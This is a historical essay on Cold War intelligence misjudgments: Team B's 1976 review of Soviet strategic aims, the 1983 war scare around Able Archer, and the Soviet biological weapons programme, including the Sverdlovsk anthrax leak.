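In 1976 American analysts had no Soviet testimony to check their judgments against, but they knew they had badly misjudged the size of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. That year the government let Team B, a panel of outsiders led by Pipes, read the classified evidence and write its own account of Soviet aims. The panel got most of its specific forecasts wrong, though its complaint about the official analysts was partly sound.

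### Who asked for the review and who wrote it

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a part-time body of business executives, retired officers and other public figures who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work. Its members had reason to be uneasy, because the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter had published evidence in 1974 that the agencies persistently underestimated Soviet forces. At about the same time, the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defence from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. In August 1975 the board's chairman asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would work from the same data as the government's analysts. William Colby, who ran the CIA, resisted and offered an internal review of past estimates instead. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) quotes a board official who remembered that review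 as so damning that Colby's successor, George Bush, had no choice but to accept the outsiders. Bush agreed in June 1976.

Three Team Bs studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives respectively. The name usually refers to the third, which Pipes led after two other candidates did not take the post. He took two members from a list that the CIA gave him and proposed nine more, of whom the agency accepted seven. They included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, and Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

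Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), explains that the organisers deliberately chose people who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to find out "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the National Intelligence Estimates suggested and, if so, to explain where the estimates had gone wrong. Pipes asked officials whether he should judge between opposing views or argue for one, and they told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimates. The panel had twelve weeks and admitted that its work suffered from the haste.

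### How the panel reasoned

Team A, the agencies' own analysts, was meanwhile drafting the yearly estimate of Soviet strategic forces. It worked mainly from data from satellites and listening posts, and projected those forces about ten years ahead. Pipes's panel searched the estimates back to the early 1960s for unstated assumptions about Soviet motives, and did not write a competing projection.

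The panel first argued that nobody can assess a weapon without some idea of what its owner wants it for. Pipes later gave the example of a man buying a knife, who could be a chef or the leader of a street gang. The panel argued that analysts who avoid the question of purpose still answer it by mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as they do. It called this the gravest cause of error in the estimates. In its view, because Americans lived in a trading democracy that two oceans had long protected, they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would rather spend the money on consumers.

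The panel proposed to correct the error with "soft" evidence, such as military writings, leaders' speeches and Russian history. From this evidence it concluded that Moscow sought world dominance and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. It then looked at Soviet forces as a whole, instead of one programme at a time, and argued that the missiles, bunkers, air defences and shelters all fitted that aim.

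Two of the panel's interpretations together meant that almost nothing short of Soviet disarmament could have counted against its view that Soviet intent was hostile. First, it treated what Soviet leaders told their own people as policy, but dismissed milder private remarks to Westerners as attempts to influence foreign opinion. Second, it accepted that Moscow had backed out of confrontations with the United States, sometimes with humiliating results, but attributed this to military weakness and expected the caution to disappear as Soviet forces grew. Either interpretation might have been correct.

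The panel also left American forces out of its analysis except to give perspective, which made the Soviet build-up look more unusual than it was. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, and Team B and others called the build-up unprecedented. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that.

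### The submarine detectors that nobody had found

American missile submarines were the hardest part of the arsenal to destroy, because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. Navies mostly find submarines by listening for them, but Soviet scientists had also been working on other methods, such as detecting a submarine's wake or its effect on the magnetic field. These methods had little chance of success within ten years, according to the 1975 estimate, and American intelligence had not seen any such system in service.

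The panel found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" given how much Moscow was spending on this research. It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some systems. Garthoff notes that the panel treated a lack of evidence as ominous when it should have been reassuring, and that the threat never arose.

Failing to find a weapon cannot make it more likely that the weapon exists. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a system is in service, and *q* the chance that American intelligence would have noticed it if it were. Assuming no false alarms, an unsuccessful search changes the probability to

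*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

With invented values of 0.3 for *p* and 0.5 for *q*, the probability falls to about 0.18. If *q* is zero, because the system is perfectly hidden or because the analysts would not recognise it, the probability stays at 0.3. Heavy spending is a good reason to start with a higher *p*, but the empty search cannot raise it further.

The panel had reason to think *q* was low, because the US Navy kept much of the evidence to itself and few analysts understood the technology. That was a fair objection to a confident ten-year forecast of Soviet failure, and the panel was right to insist that the chance of success was not zero. But it had no grounds for suggesting that the missing system might already be at sea.

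### Bombers, missiles, shelters and money

The American and Soviet governments were arguing over whether an arms treaty should count the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, as an intercontinental weapon. Most American agencies thought it could fly about 2,800 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. A recent CIA analysis put the figure at 1,850 to 2,100. Team B thought the difference didn't matter, because with two refuellings in the air even the weakest version could reach targets more than 3,000 miles away. It acknowledged that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft and seldom practised refuelling, which suggested that the bomber was meant for Europe and China. But it noted that the United States planned to refuel its own shorter-range FB-111 bombers on their way to Soviet targets. Here the panel was itself mirror-imaging, by using American plans as a guide to Soviet ones. Garthoff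 judges that Team B considerably overestimated the Backfire's range. Team B also expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 of the aircraft by early 1984, when the actual number was 235.

Missile accuracy mattered more, because it determined whether a Soviet first strike could destroy American missiles in their silos. Engineers measure it by the circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. If that radius is *c* and a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *r*, the chance that one warhead succeeds is roughly

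1 − (1/2)^(*r*²/*c*²).

Suppose *r* is 300 metres and the attacker aims two warheads at each silo. The warheads destroy the silo 22 percent of the time if their error is 700 metres, 54 percent if it is 400 metres, and 86 percent if it is 250 metres. A modest mistake about accuracy can therefore make a poor first-strike weapon look dangerous.

In 1974 the agencies agreed that the newest Soviet missiles had an error of about 470 metres. The Team B panel on accuracy thought they were more accurate, and later estimates generally assumed an error of about 400 metres. When the Soviets began testing improved versions in 1977, American analysts estimated their error at 220 to 280 metres. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked these numbers against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the arms-industry official who also spoke to Hines. The papers show that the first missiles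 had an error of 650 to 700 metres and the improved ones 350 to 430. Missiles accurate to 220 metres did not enter service until 1988. The agencies had therefore overestimated Soviet accuracy even before Team B, which may have persuaded them to overestimate it further.

These errors fed the fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when Moscow could supposedly destroy most American land-based missiles. The 1981 National Intelligence Estimate reported that a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo could already be expected to destroy 75 to 80 percent of them. Podvig calculated that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991.

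Americans also overestimated how strong Soviet silos were. They thought the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest were built for 1,500, and about 40 percent were built for 150 or less. They expected about 10,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by 1988, but Soviet plans called for 6,200 to 6,500. Podvig infers from the papers that Moscow mainly wanted missiles that could survive an attack or be launched during one. The Soviet Union had worked on guided warheads that would have been much more accurate, but it fielded none of them in the late 1970s or early 1980s. The papers come from one official's collection, so they can't establish what every Soviet leader wanted, but they support what the retired officers told their American interviewers, and they include test results as well as recollections.

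The same papers are more favourable to Team B on the SS-16, a long-range missile that could be moved by truck. The panel doubted the agencies' view that the programme would stay small, with perhaps 60 missiles. Soviet planners in the mid-1970s intended to deploy about 260 by 1985. They deployed none, because the missile proved unsatisfactory and Moscow agreed to give it up in arms talks. Garthoff counts the panel's view of the SS-16 as another of its errors, but in 1976 that view was closer to the Soviet plan than the agencies' was.

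On civil defence, Team B cited a Soviet goal of keeping deaths in a nuclear war below 10 million. It saw no reason Moscow would not reduce casualties to an acceptable level if its efforts continued. The Soviet effort was real, and the agencies had neglected it. The panel put its cost at about a billion dollars a year. But Garthoff calls the programme large and ineffective, and the Soviet General Staff had assumed 80 million Soviet deaths in a 1972 exercise. The panel treated evidence of shelters, drills and official targets as evidence that the targets were achievable.

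Military spending was the hardest of these matters to measure. Walsh explains in *Expenditure Debate* that analysts had to convert roubles into dollars for a secretive command economy whose military work was spread over many ministries. Team B was right that the agencies' estimates had been far too low. An informant who had seen the 1970 Soviet defence budget reported a figure twice the American estimate. But the panel also argued that civilian economic needs had not restrained Soviet strategic forces and were unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. Garthoff reports that Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not increase it for the next nine years. The CIA's finding that the military took a larger share of Soviet output could mean that Moscow was very determined, or that its arms factories were very inefficient.

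### The case for Team B

The agencies' record in the 1960s is the strongest evidence in the panel's favour. After overcounting Soviet missiles during the "missile gap" scare, they spent years predicting far too few. Garthoff, a severe critic of Team B, sets out the forecasts of Soviet intercontinental missiles.

| Year of estimate | Missiles forecast | Forecast for | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
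| 1963 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400–700 | 1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500–1,000 | 1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800–1,200 | 1976 | 1,601 |

The estimators had assumed that Moscow would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack. Team B blamed this mistake on mirror-imaging, but Garthoff's explanation is that the estimators credited the Soviets with a restraint their own government did not show. The United States also said that it mainly wanted to deter, yet it was building more than 1,000 missiles. The estimates would have been much closer if analysts had expected Moscow to do what Washington was actually doing.

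The intelligence agencies' own staff conceded part of Team B's case. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a draft review from February 1977, upholds the charge of mirror-imaging and agrees that analysts had put too little work into understanding Soviet motives. It rejects the suggestion that they had played down the threat to suit government policy. It also describes Team B's own view as "asserted, not documented", which is true of much of Team B's report. Later Soviet testimony supported Team B on one large point, that Moscow had sought superiority. Team B also wrote that Soviet leaders wanted to be ready to strike first if war seemed imminent, which fits what several of the retired officers said about pre-emption.

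Pipes replied to his critics in 1986, when the report was still secret. He complained that they had asked about Team B's motives and the political effects of its findings, but never whether the Soviet Union was seeking superiority. He said many of them also confused that question with whether Moscow was already ahead or was about to attack. He defended the panel's long criticism of past estimates by arguing that a new estimate would be of little use if the CIA went back to its old methods. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) similarly argues that American assessments of adversaries still suffer from some of the faults that Team B identified.

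Others argued that critics judged the panel by the wrong standard. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), objected that the choice of members predetermined the outcome. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that the panel's purpose was to find out why the estimates had been too low, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar review in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. On this view, a hard-line review succeeds if it exposes weak reasoning, even if its own predictions turn out to be wrong.

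That is a good defence of commissioning such a review, but a weaker one of this report. Team B presented its view as a finding, not as one side of an argument. It wrote that "all the evidence" pointed to an unwavering Soviet drive for world dominance, and that within ten years Moscow might expect enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for disarmament. Nobody set up a panel to argue that the agencies were overrating the Soviet threat, and the one-sided challenge lacked the capable opponent and neutral judge it needed. When the teams met on 5 November 1976, the CIA sent junior analysts to argue with generals and professors, and Pipes recalls one of them sitting open-mouthed, unable to answer a question.

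### What it changed

Pipes believed he had won. In December he listened "with mounting disbelief" as Team A presented an estimate that, he thought, agreed with his panel on every essential point. He suspected Bush had ordered the changes. The Senate committee rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", and Garthoff considers Team B's direct effect small. He says the panel encouraged the hawks in military intelligence and made some CIA judgments less definite, but he attributes the changes on particular weapons to new evidence. By March 1980 the CIA's text again described the two sides as roughly equal in nuclear strength.

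Podvig thinks Team B had more influence, both on the accuracy figures and on the later official judgment that Moscow aimed to "fight, survive, and win" a nuclear war. The Senate committee had found the two technical panels the most rewarding because they and the agencies had listened to each other. If Podvig is right about the accuracy figures, that praise was misplaced on missile accuracy, because the exchange moved the estimate further from the truth.

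Historians are also divided over whether the panel was right. Anne Cahn's book *Killing Détente* (1998), which Garthoff recommends, is subtitled *The Right Attacks the CIA*. But the encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes a later author who admits that the panel made mistakes but says Russian sources prove it "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". This claim is hard to accept for the Backfire, missile accuracy or spending, but more plausible for the Soviet search for superiority.

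Team B probably had more influence outside the intelligence estimates than on them. Its conclusions reached the front page of the *New York Times* on 26 December 1976, and little more than a year later Moynihan wrote that they had gone "from heresy to respectability". Pipes joined the National Security Council staff under Reagan, and says that the estimates written after 1976 had a major influence on Reagan's defence policy. Hines thinks that defence secretaries in the 1970s knew enough to discount slanted analysis, but that some of their successors in the 1980s did not. In "Team B: The trillion dollar experiment", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Cahn and the historian John Prados asked whether the outsiders had contributed to the American build-up of the 1980s. Team B was not solely responsible, since Soviet missile deployments were alarming Americans anyway. The fear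 that American silos were vulnerable helped to justify a new missile, the MX. In 1983 a presidential commission concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, and recommended putting the MX in the existing silos.

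## The 1983 war scare

In 1983, a presidential commission dismissed American fears of a disarming Soviet attack. That same year, Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs of a disarming American attack, which nobody in Washington intended. Historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the possibility and whether a NATO exercise that November brought the two alliances close to nuclear war. If Soviet leaders did fear an attack, they overestimated American aggressive intent much as Pipes had overestimated theirs, and most American analysts failed to notice their fear.

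### From Operation RYaN to Able Archer

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers in a secret speech that they must not miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Historians call the effort to detect such preparations Operation RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published the speech from KGB files in Ukraine.

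Andropov succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, and relations with Washington got worse over the following year. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced plans for a defence against missiles. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system signalled that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In October American troops invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada after a communist coup there.

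NATO was also about to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, including the Pershing II. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. Its range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. They overestimated the missile much as Team B had overestimated the Backfire bomber. These figures come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the American government released in 2015. The same board had asked for Team B.

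In early November, NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practised asking for permission to use nuclear weapons and passing on the order. In the script, which the National Security Archive (2016) published, NATO fires a limited number of nuclear weapons, fails to stop the enemy, and then fires many more. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on alert around the time of the exercise and later stood down without incident.

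### How a watch list can raise a false alarm

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), describes the signs of a coming attack that the KGB and its allies planned to watch for. These included unusually full car parks at the White House, officials abruptly leaving dinners, large blood drives, troops receiving protective suits, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. The services did not settle the final list of 292 items until 1986.

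Most of these signs also appear for innocent reasons. Suppose each of the 292 signs had a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of appearing in an ordinary week, independently of the others. About six would appear in an average week, and a week with none would come about once in seven years. Analysts therefore need to know how many signs are normal before they can recognise an unusual number. This is harder in practice because a single unrelated event can set off several signs at once. In late October, American bases tightened their security after a bomb killed American marines in Beirut, and coded traffic between Washington and London increased because the United States had invaded Grenada, a former British colony. Soviet intelligence regarded both changes as possible preparations for an attack.

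The way Moscow collected reports added to the problem. Jones's *Forecasting Nuclear War* quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, calling the operation "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. Their reports were therefore poor evidence of an attack, but a reader in Moscow could take them for the officers' own judgment and ask for more. The London office ignored the requests at first. Once it realised that Moscow was serious, it sent reports in the summer of 1983 that Gordievsky later thought might have fed the alarm, according to *Editorial Note*, an appendix to a volume of diplomatic records that the State Department published in 2021.

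The advisory board describes a second possible source of false alarms, a KGB computer model that had been running since 1979. The model used 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 percent and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the figure was 45. Because the experts had assumed that the United States might attack if it ever got far enough ahead, a bad year for the Soviet economy would look like a growing danger of war, whatever Washington intended. The board repeats a claim, with its source redacted, that Moscow would strike within weeks if the figure fell below 40, but it found no sign that any military plan depended on the model.

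Miles thinks such accounts make far too much of RYaN, which in 1983 was still a research project at a KGB institute. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spying, considered it a burdensome waste of time. Miles's account is hard to reconcile with the board's description of a working model that produced monthly reports for the Politburo, unless the two accounts concern different parts of the programme.

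Miles shows that Soviet leaders had no finished system to warn them of an attack. His evidence does less damage to Gordievsky's account of a vicious circle, which needs only instructions, officers who obey them and worried readers of their reports. Miles himself says that the KGB had sent some of its foreign offices instructions and a list of warning signs by February 1983.

### Reasons to think the fear was real

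The advisory board concluded that the United States might have placed its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". It had read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It had no comparable access to the Soviet side, and urged the government to question Soviet officials while their country was opening up.

The board relied on a pattern of unusual Soviet measures. In the early 1980s Moscow recalled reservists, lengthened military service, and cut the time missile submarines on duty had to get ready to fire from four hours to 20 minutes. In 1984 it kept army trucks back from the harvest, apparently for the first time since the Second World War. William Casey, the director of the CIA, drew Reagan's attention to such steps in June 1984. He argued that, unlike angry speeches, these measures used up resources and annoyed consumers and troops,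 which made the Soviet expressions of concern more believable. This is a good argument that the concern wasn't pure propaganda, but it doesn't settle what the Soviets were worried about. A government that expected a more dangerous decade, but no imminent attack, would also improve its readiness.

Soviet observers also had reasons to find this particular exercise suspicious. Some of its features matched signs on the KGB's list, according to the National Security Archive. A British intelligence summary from March 1984 reported that NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at full alert, but this time messages raised them from normal readiness in stages. In February 1984, a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff described NATO's 1983 exercises as hard to tell apart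 from preparations for a large-scale attack.

Gordievsky made the most alarming claim. He said that on 8 or 9 November the KGB sent its foreign offices an urgent telegram wrongly reporting an alert at American bases, and that Moscow feared a countdown to nuclear war had begun. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who were then at the Washington embassy do not remember it. Miles, following another historian, Mark Kramer, suspects that Gordievsky misread a routine report of rumours.

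Nate Jones, who edited a book of documents on the Able Archer exercise, debated the evidence with Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, in *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass, 2017). Jones cites British papers from spring 1984 that describe "an unprecedented Soviet reaction" to the exercise. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was worried enough to ask her ministers how to reduce the risk of Moscow misjudging the West and overreacting. Barrass, who studied this material while on the committee, doubts that the unreleased British report would help Jones's case. He accepts that many Soviet people were frightened, but not that Andropov, the defence minister or the General Staff expected a first strike during Able Archer. He points out that an American surprise attack would have begun with Pershing II missiles, none of which had yet arrived.

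### Reasons to think Moscow stayed calm

Miles used archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries, which most earlier writers had not used. In September 1983 East Germany's defence minister told the country's leader, Erich Honecker, that the coming exercises would proceed as in previous years. In a paper written beforehand, the East German military outlined the script and explained that its nuclear war was for training and did not reflect how NATO saw the world situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about Able Archer.

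These papers show that the allied services knew what the exercise was for. They are weaker evidence of the mood during it, because the East Germans wrote theirs beforehand and the Czechoslovak report dates from 1984, when everybody knew no attack had come. They also cannot show what the KGB or the Soviet General Staff was thinking, since much of the Soviet material remains closed.

The Soviet leadership's actions are better evidence. The Politburo held an emergency meeting the day after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner. It held none over Able Archer, and its next meeting, on 15 November, covered only domestic business. On 24 November it decided not to shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. Andropov was by then too ill to leave his bed, and Jones has suggested that the important conversations took place at his bedside, but Andropov's bodyguards remembered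 no emergency visits. Soviet doctrine also required the Politburo's involvement in a pre-emptive strike.

Former officials mostly agree with Miles. Anatoly Chernyaev, later Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, denied that there was any real fear of a nuclear attack. General Danilevich, who had described Brezhnev's terror at the button in 1972, vividly remembered the tension of 1983 but said that nobody had expected an immediate strike. These men had reason to present the Soviet command as steady, but it would be odd for so many of them to forget, or agree to hide, a week in which they had expected nuclear war. In July 1981, Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting.

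The September false alarm is also evidence that Soviet leaders were not primed for an attack. Petrov dismissed the satellite warning at once, and the General Staff accepted his judgment. Officers who expected an American strike would probably have been harder to persuade.

In *Article Review 1024*, Torigian (2021) finds Miles convincing and takes the episode as a warning to scholars who study foreign governments only through American archives. But he questions how much the episode shows about the stability of nuclear deterrence. If Soviet observers recognised Able Archer as a familiar yearly exercise, their calm does not show how they would have handled something that looked like an attack. He thinks the September alarm may be a better test.

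### The aircraft on alert

Miles traces most of the literature on the scare back to Gordievsky, but the evidence for the Soviet air alert does not depend on him. American eavesdroppers detected the alert, and Gordievsky knew nothing about it.

The fullest account comes from Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe at the time, in a memorandum he wrote as he was retiring in January 1989. The *Editorial Note* reprints it. On 5 November 1983 Perroots read in an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to have one squadron armed and ready to take off within 30 minutes, which would have meant at least 108 aircraft if the order applied to every regiment. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight and balance problem. Perroots's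 analysts guessed that its crews were loading real weapons in a combination they had never used before.

Perroots's commander asked him whether American forces should raise their own alert. Perroots advised waiting because the evidence was too thin. A month later he read in a second intercept report that the Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that if he had known this in November, he was not sure what he would have advised. He had also learned from Gordievsky's debriefing that KGB analysts expected any NATO attack to come from the stage of alert that the exercise was simulating that day.

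Miles knew of the air alert and regards it as an ordinary response to a large NATO exercise. He notes that the Soviets ended it on 9 November, just as the exercise script turned to nuclear weapons, when they should have been most alert if they feared a trick. He also cites Marshal Akhromeev, who said there had been no general alert. But the report about nuclear preparations in Poland became public only in 2021, the year after Miles's article. Pilots may practise loading nuclear weapons for the same reason that NATO staffs practise ordering their use, and the report does not show that anyone in Moscow had decided to strike. It does suggest that the two sides could have frightened each other without any decision by the Politburo, for instance if an American commander had armed his own aircraft in response.

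The State Department reissued its volume in 2025 without the 15 pages that contain the memorandum, after courts had upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original. The National Security Archive (2025) republished the pages that November, together with a CIA study of how Warsaw Pact officers expected a nuclear war to begin. The study says that Soviet doctrine had "a strong bias for preemption on a massive scale", which agrees with what retired Soviet officers later told Hines and colleagues. It acknowledges that it is unclear how far the war scare was a real fear of imminent war and how far Soviet officials used it for their own ends. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, suggests that it was both.

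None of these records shows Soviet leaders preparing to attack during Able Archer, so the popular story that the world was on the brink of nuclear war goes well beyond the evidence. We still do not know how dangerous the air alert was or what the Soviet commanders who received the order believed.

### Seven years of argument in Washington

The American agencies first addressed the question in a special estimate in May 1984, six months after the exercise. Fritz Ermarth, who had written about Soviet nuclear strategy in 1978, was responsible for it. The estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that their talk of war was mainly propaganda. Ermarth later said the Soviets had been "rattling their pots and pans". The agencies admitted in the same estimate that they had inadequate information about Soviet leaders' state of mind. A second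 estimate in August repeated the conclusion in almost the same words, although Casey had sent Reagan his list of costly Soviet measures between the two.

After Gordievsky escaped to Britain in 1985, the agencies changed their minds more than once. In a December 1987 estimate, they concluded that top Soviet leaders had generally not considered a surprise attack in peacetime a serious prospect. In 1988, they accepted in a tightly restricted annex to another estimate that some leaders had seen an increased threat of war. That December, they returned to their earlier doubts in the main estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, which many more officials read. The CIA historian Ben Fischer (1997) judged that the Soviet alarm was closer to genuine fear than to disinformation.

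The advisory board disagreed with the 1984 estimates, but its main complaint was about how the analysts had reached them. They had chosen the likeliest explanation and explained away whatever didn't fit. The board wanted them to set out each serious possibility with two weights, the probability that it was true and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Let *p* be the probability that the Soviet fear was real, *D* the damage from ignoring a real fear, and *W* the cost of taking precautions against a false one. Precautions are then worth taking when

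*p* > *W* / (*D* + *W*).

If *D* is 50 times *W*, a probability of 2 percent is enough to justify a precaution. Perroots proposed a minor precaution of this kind, moving the exercise away from the Soviet holiday on 7 November, when American analysts had trouble telling whether the Soviet air force was grounded or on holiday. NATO would have given up far more by cancelling the Pershing deployment, so that step would have required much stronger evidence of Soviet fear. The method therefore allows for the suspicion, common in Washington, that Moscow was exaggerating its alarm to stop the missiles.

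Reagan's own view is disputed. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. The following year, according to the National Security Archive, he wondered whether "maybe they are scared of us". Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser at the time, said in 1988 that Reagan had thought the fear was either too strange to worry about or a fabrication he could ignore, and had long planned to seek better relations anyway. The diary is better evidence than McFarlane's later recollection. Torigian observes that belief in the scare helped turn Reagan towards a steadier relationship with Moscow, so the belief affected the Cold War even if it was mistaken.

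Whichever account of November 1983 is right, each government misread what the other was afraid of. Washington wanted the MX missile partly because it feared for its own silos, but Soviet officials saw the missile as a weapon for destroying theirs. Even on Miles's account, they feared that accurate missiles would one day be able to disarm them and that Reagan's planned defences would stop whatever they had left to fire back. American analysts recognised that the Soviets worried about the balance of power five or ten years ahead, but in the 1984 estimates they treated Soviet talk of an American attack as a tactic. McFarlane told the board that he had found it hard to believe the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous.

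## Where the Soviet Union was more reckless than believed

Although American analysts exaggerated the Soviet Union's readiness to start a war, Western observers often underestimated its recklessness in other areas. Its violations of the treaty banning biological weapons were more extensive than even its accusers believed. Its nuclear industry also kept running a type of reactor for years after the designers had learned that an emergency shutdown could cause a power surge.

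### A banned weapon, made in secret

In November 1969 the United States gave up offensive biological weapons and then destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already abandoned its own programme, proposed a treaty to ban them worldwide. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed British clauses that would have banned research and provided for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which they signed in April 1972, banned developing, making or keeping these weapons but included no way to check compliance.

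At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. Its scientists had until then bred dangerous germs by selection, but now used genetic engineering to make germs that could resist antibiotics, evade vaccines and escape detection. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a project called Hunter that sought to combine bacteria with viruses, so that an antibiotic that killed the bacteria would release the virus.

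The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 research and production sites. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. Seven or eight factories were kept ready to start producing thousands of tons of agent within a year if war seemed to be coming.

The Soviet biological weapons program violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale, but it is poor evidence of a plan to attack the United States. The Soviet military had spray tanks for medium bombers and small bombs for aircraft to drop, neither of which could reach American territory beyond Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for intercontinental missiles and infers that the targets would have been in Europe and China. Despite the program's genetic work, the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of unmodified strains.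 After a 900-page study, he and Zilinskas could not say why Moscow wanted the weapons or when it would have used them.

Leitenberg says the programme was kept going by a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission. The Commission had also pressed missiles on the armed forces that they did not want. The biologists may have wanted weapons money to rebuild their field, which was in ruins after Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

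### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, failed to replace a filter in a vent. Anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhoods downwind and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

Declassified reports in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) show that American intelligence noticed nothing for six months. In October 1979 a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a rumour of a germ accident, but the CIA judged the evidence insufficient. Analysts then went back to satellite photographs and intercepted messages from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. By 1980 the CIA considered the case for a biological weapons accident circumstantial but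 "compelling".

The agencies were right about the cause but wrong about how the later victims were infected. Inhaled anthrax spores can take weeks to cause illness, as forgotten studies from the 1950s had shown, but the analysts thought that inhaled anthrax killed within days. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, the analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle.

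The mistake helped convince Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, that the whole accusation was doubtful. The CIA had asked him to review the evidence. He saw no sign of the intestinal anthrax that should have been there if the agencies' account was right, and concluded that their sources were unreliable. The same agencies were accusing Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that Meselson helped discredit. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present the meat story in the United States, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

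After Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted the truth in 1992, Meselson led a team to the city and found that he had been wrong. His group's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. He still thought that a gram of spores or less had escaped, an amount that could have come from the defensive research the treaty allows. American weapons experts thought that pounds must have escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said the plant made anthrax on an industrial scale.

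Meselson had fair reasons to distrust the agencies' sources, but the failure of the yellow rain charge was not evidence about Sverdlovsk. The Reagan administration, which many scientists suspected of exaggerating, had understated the problem. After the accident, Moscow moved production to a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". The West learned how big the programme was mainly from defectors, beginning with the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik in October 1989.

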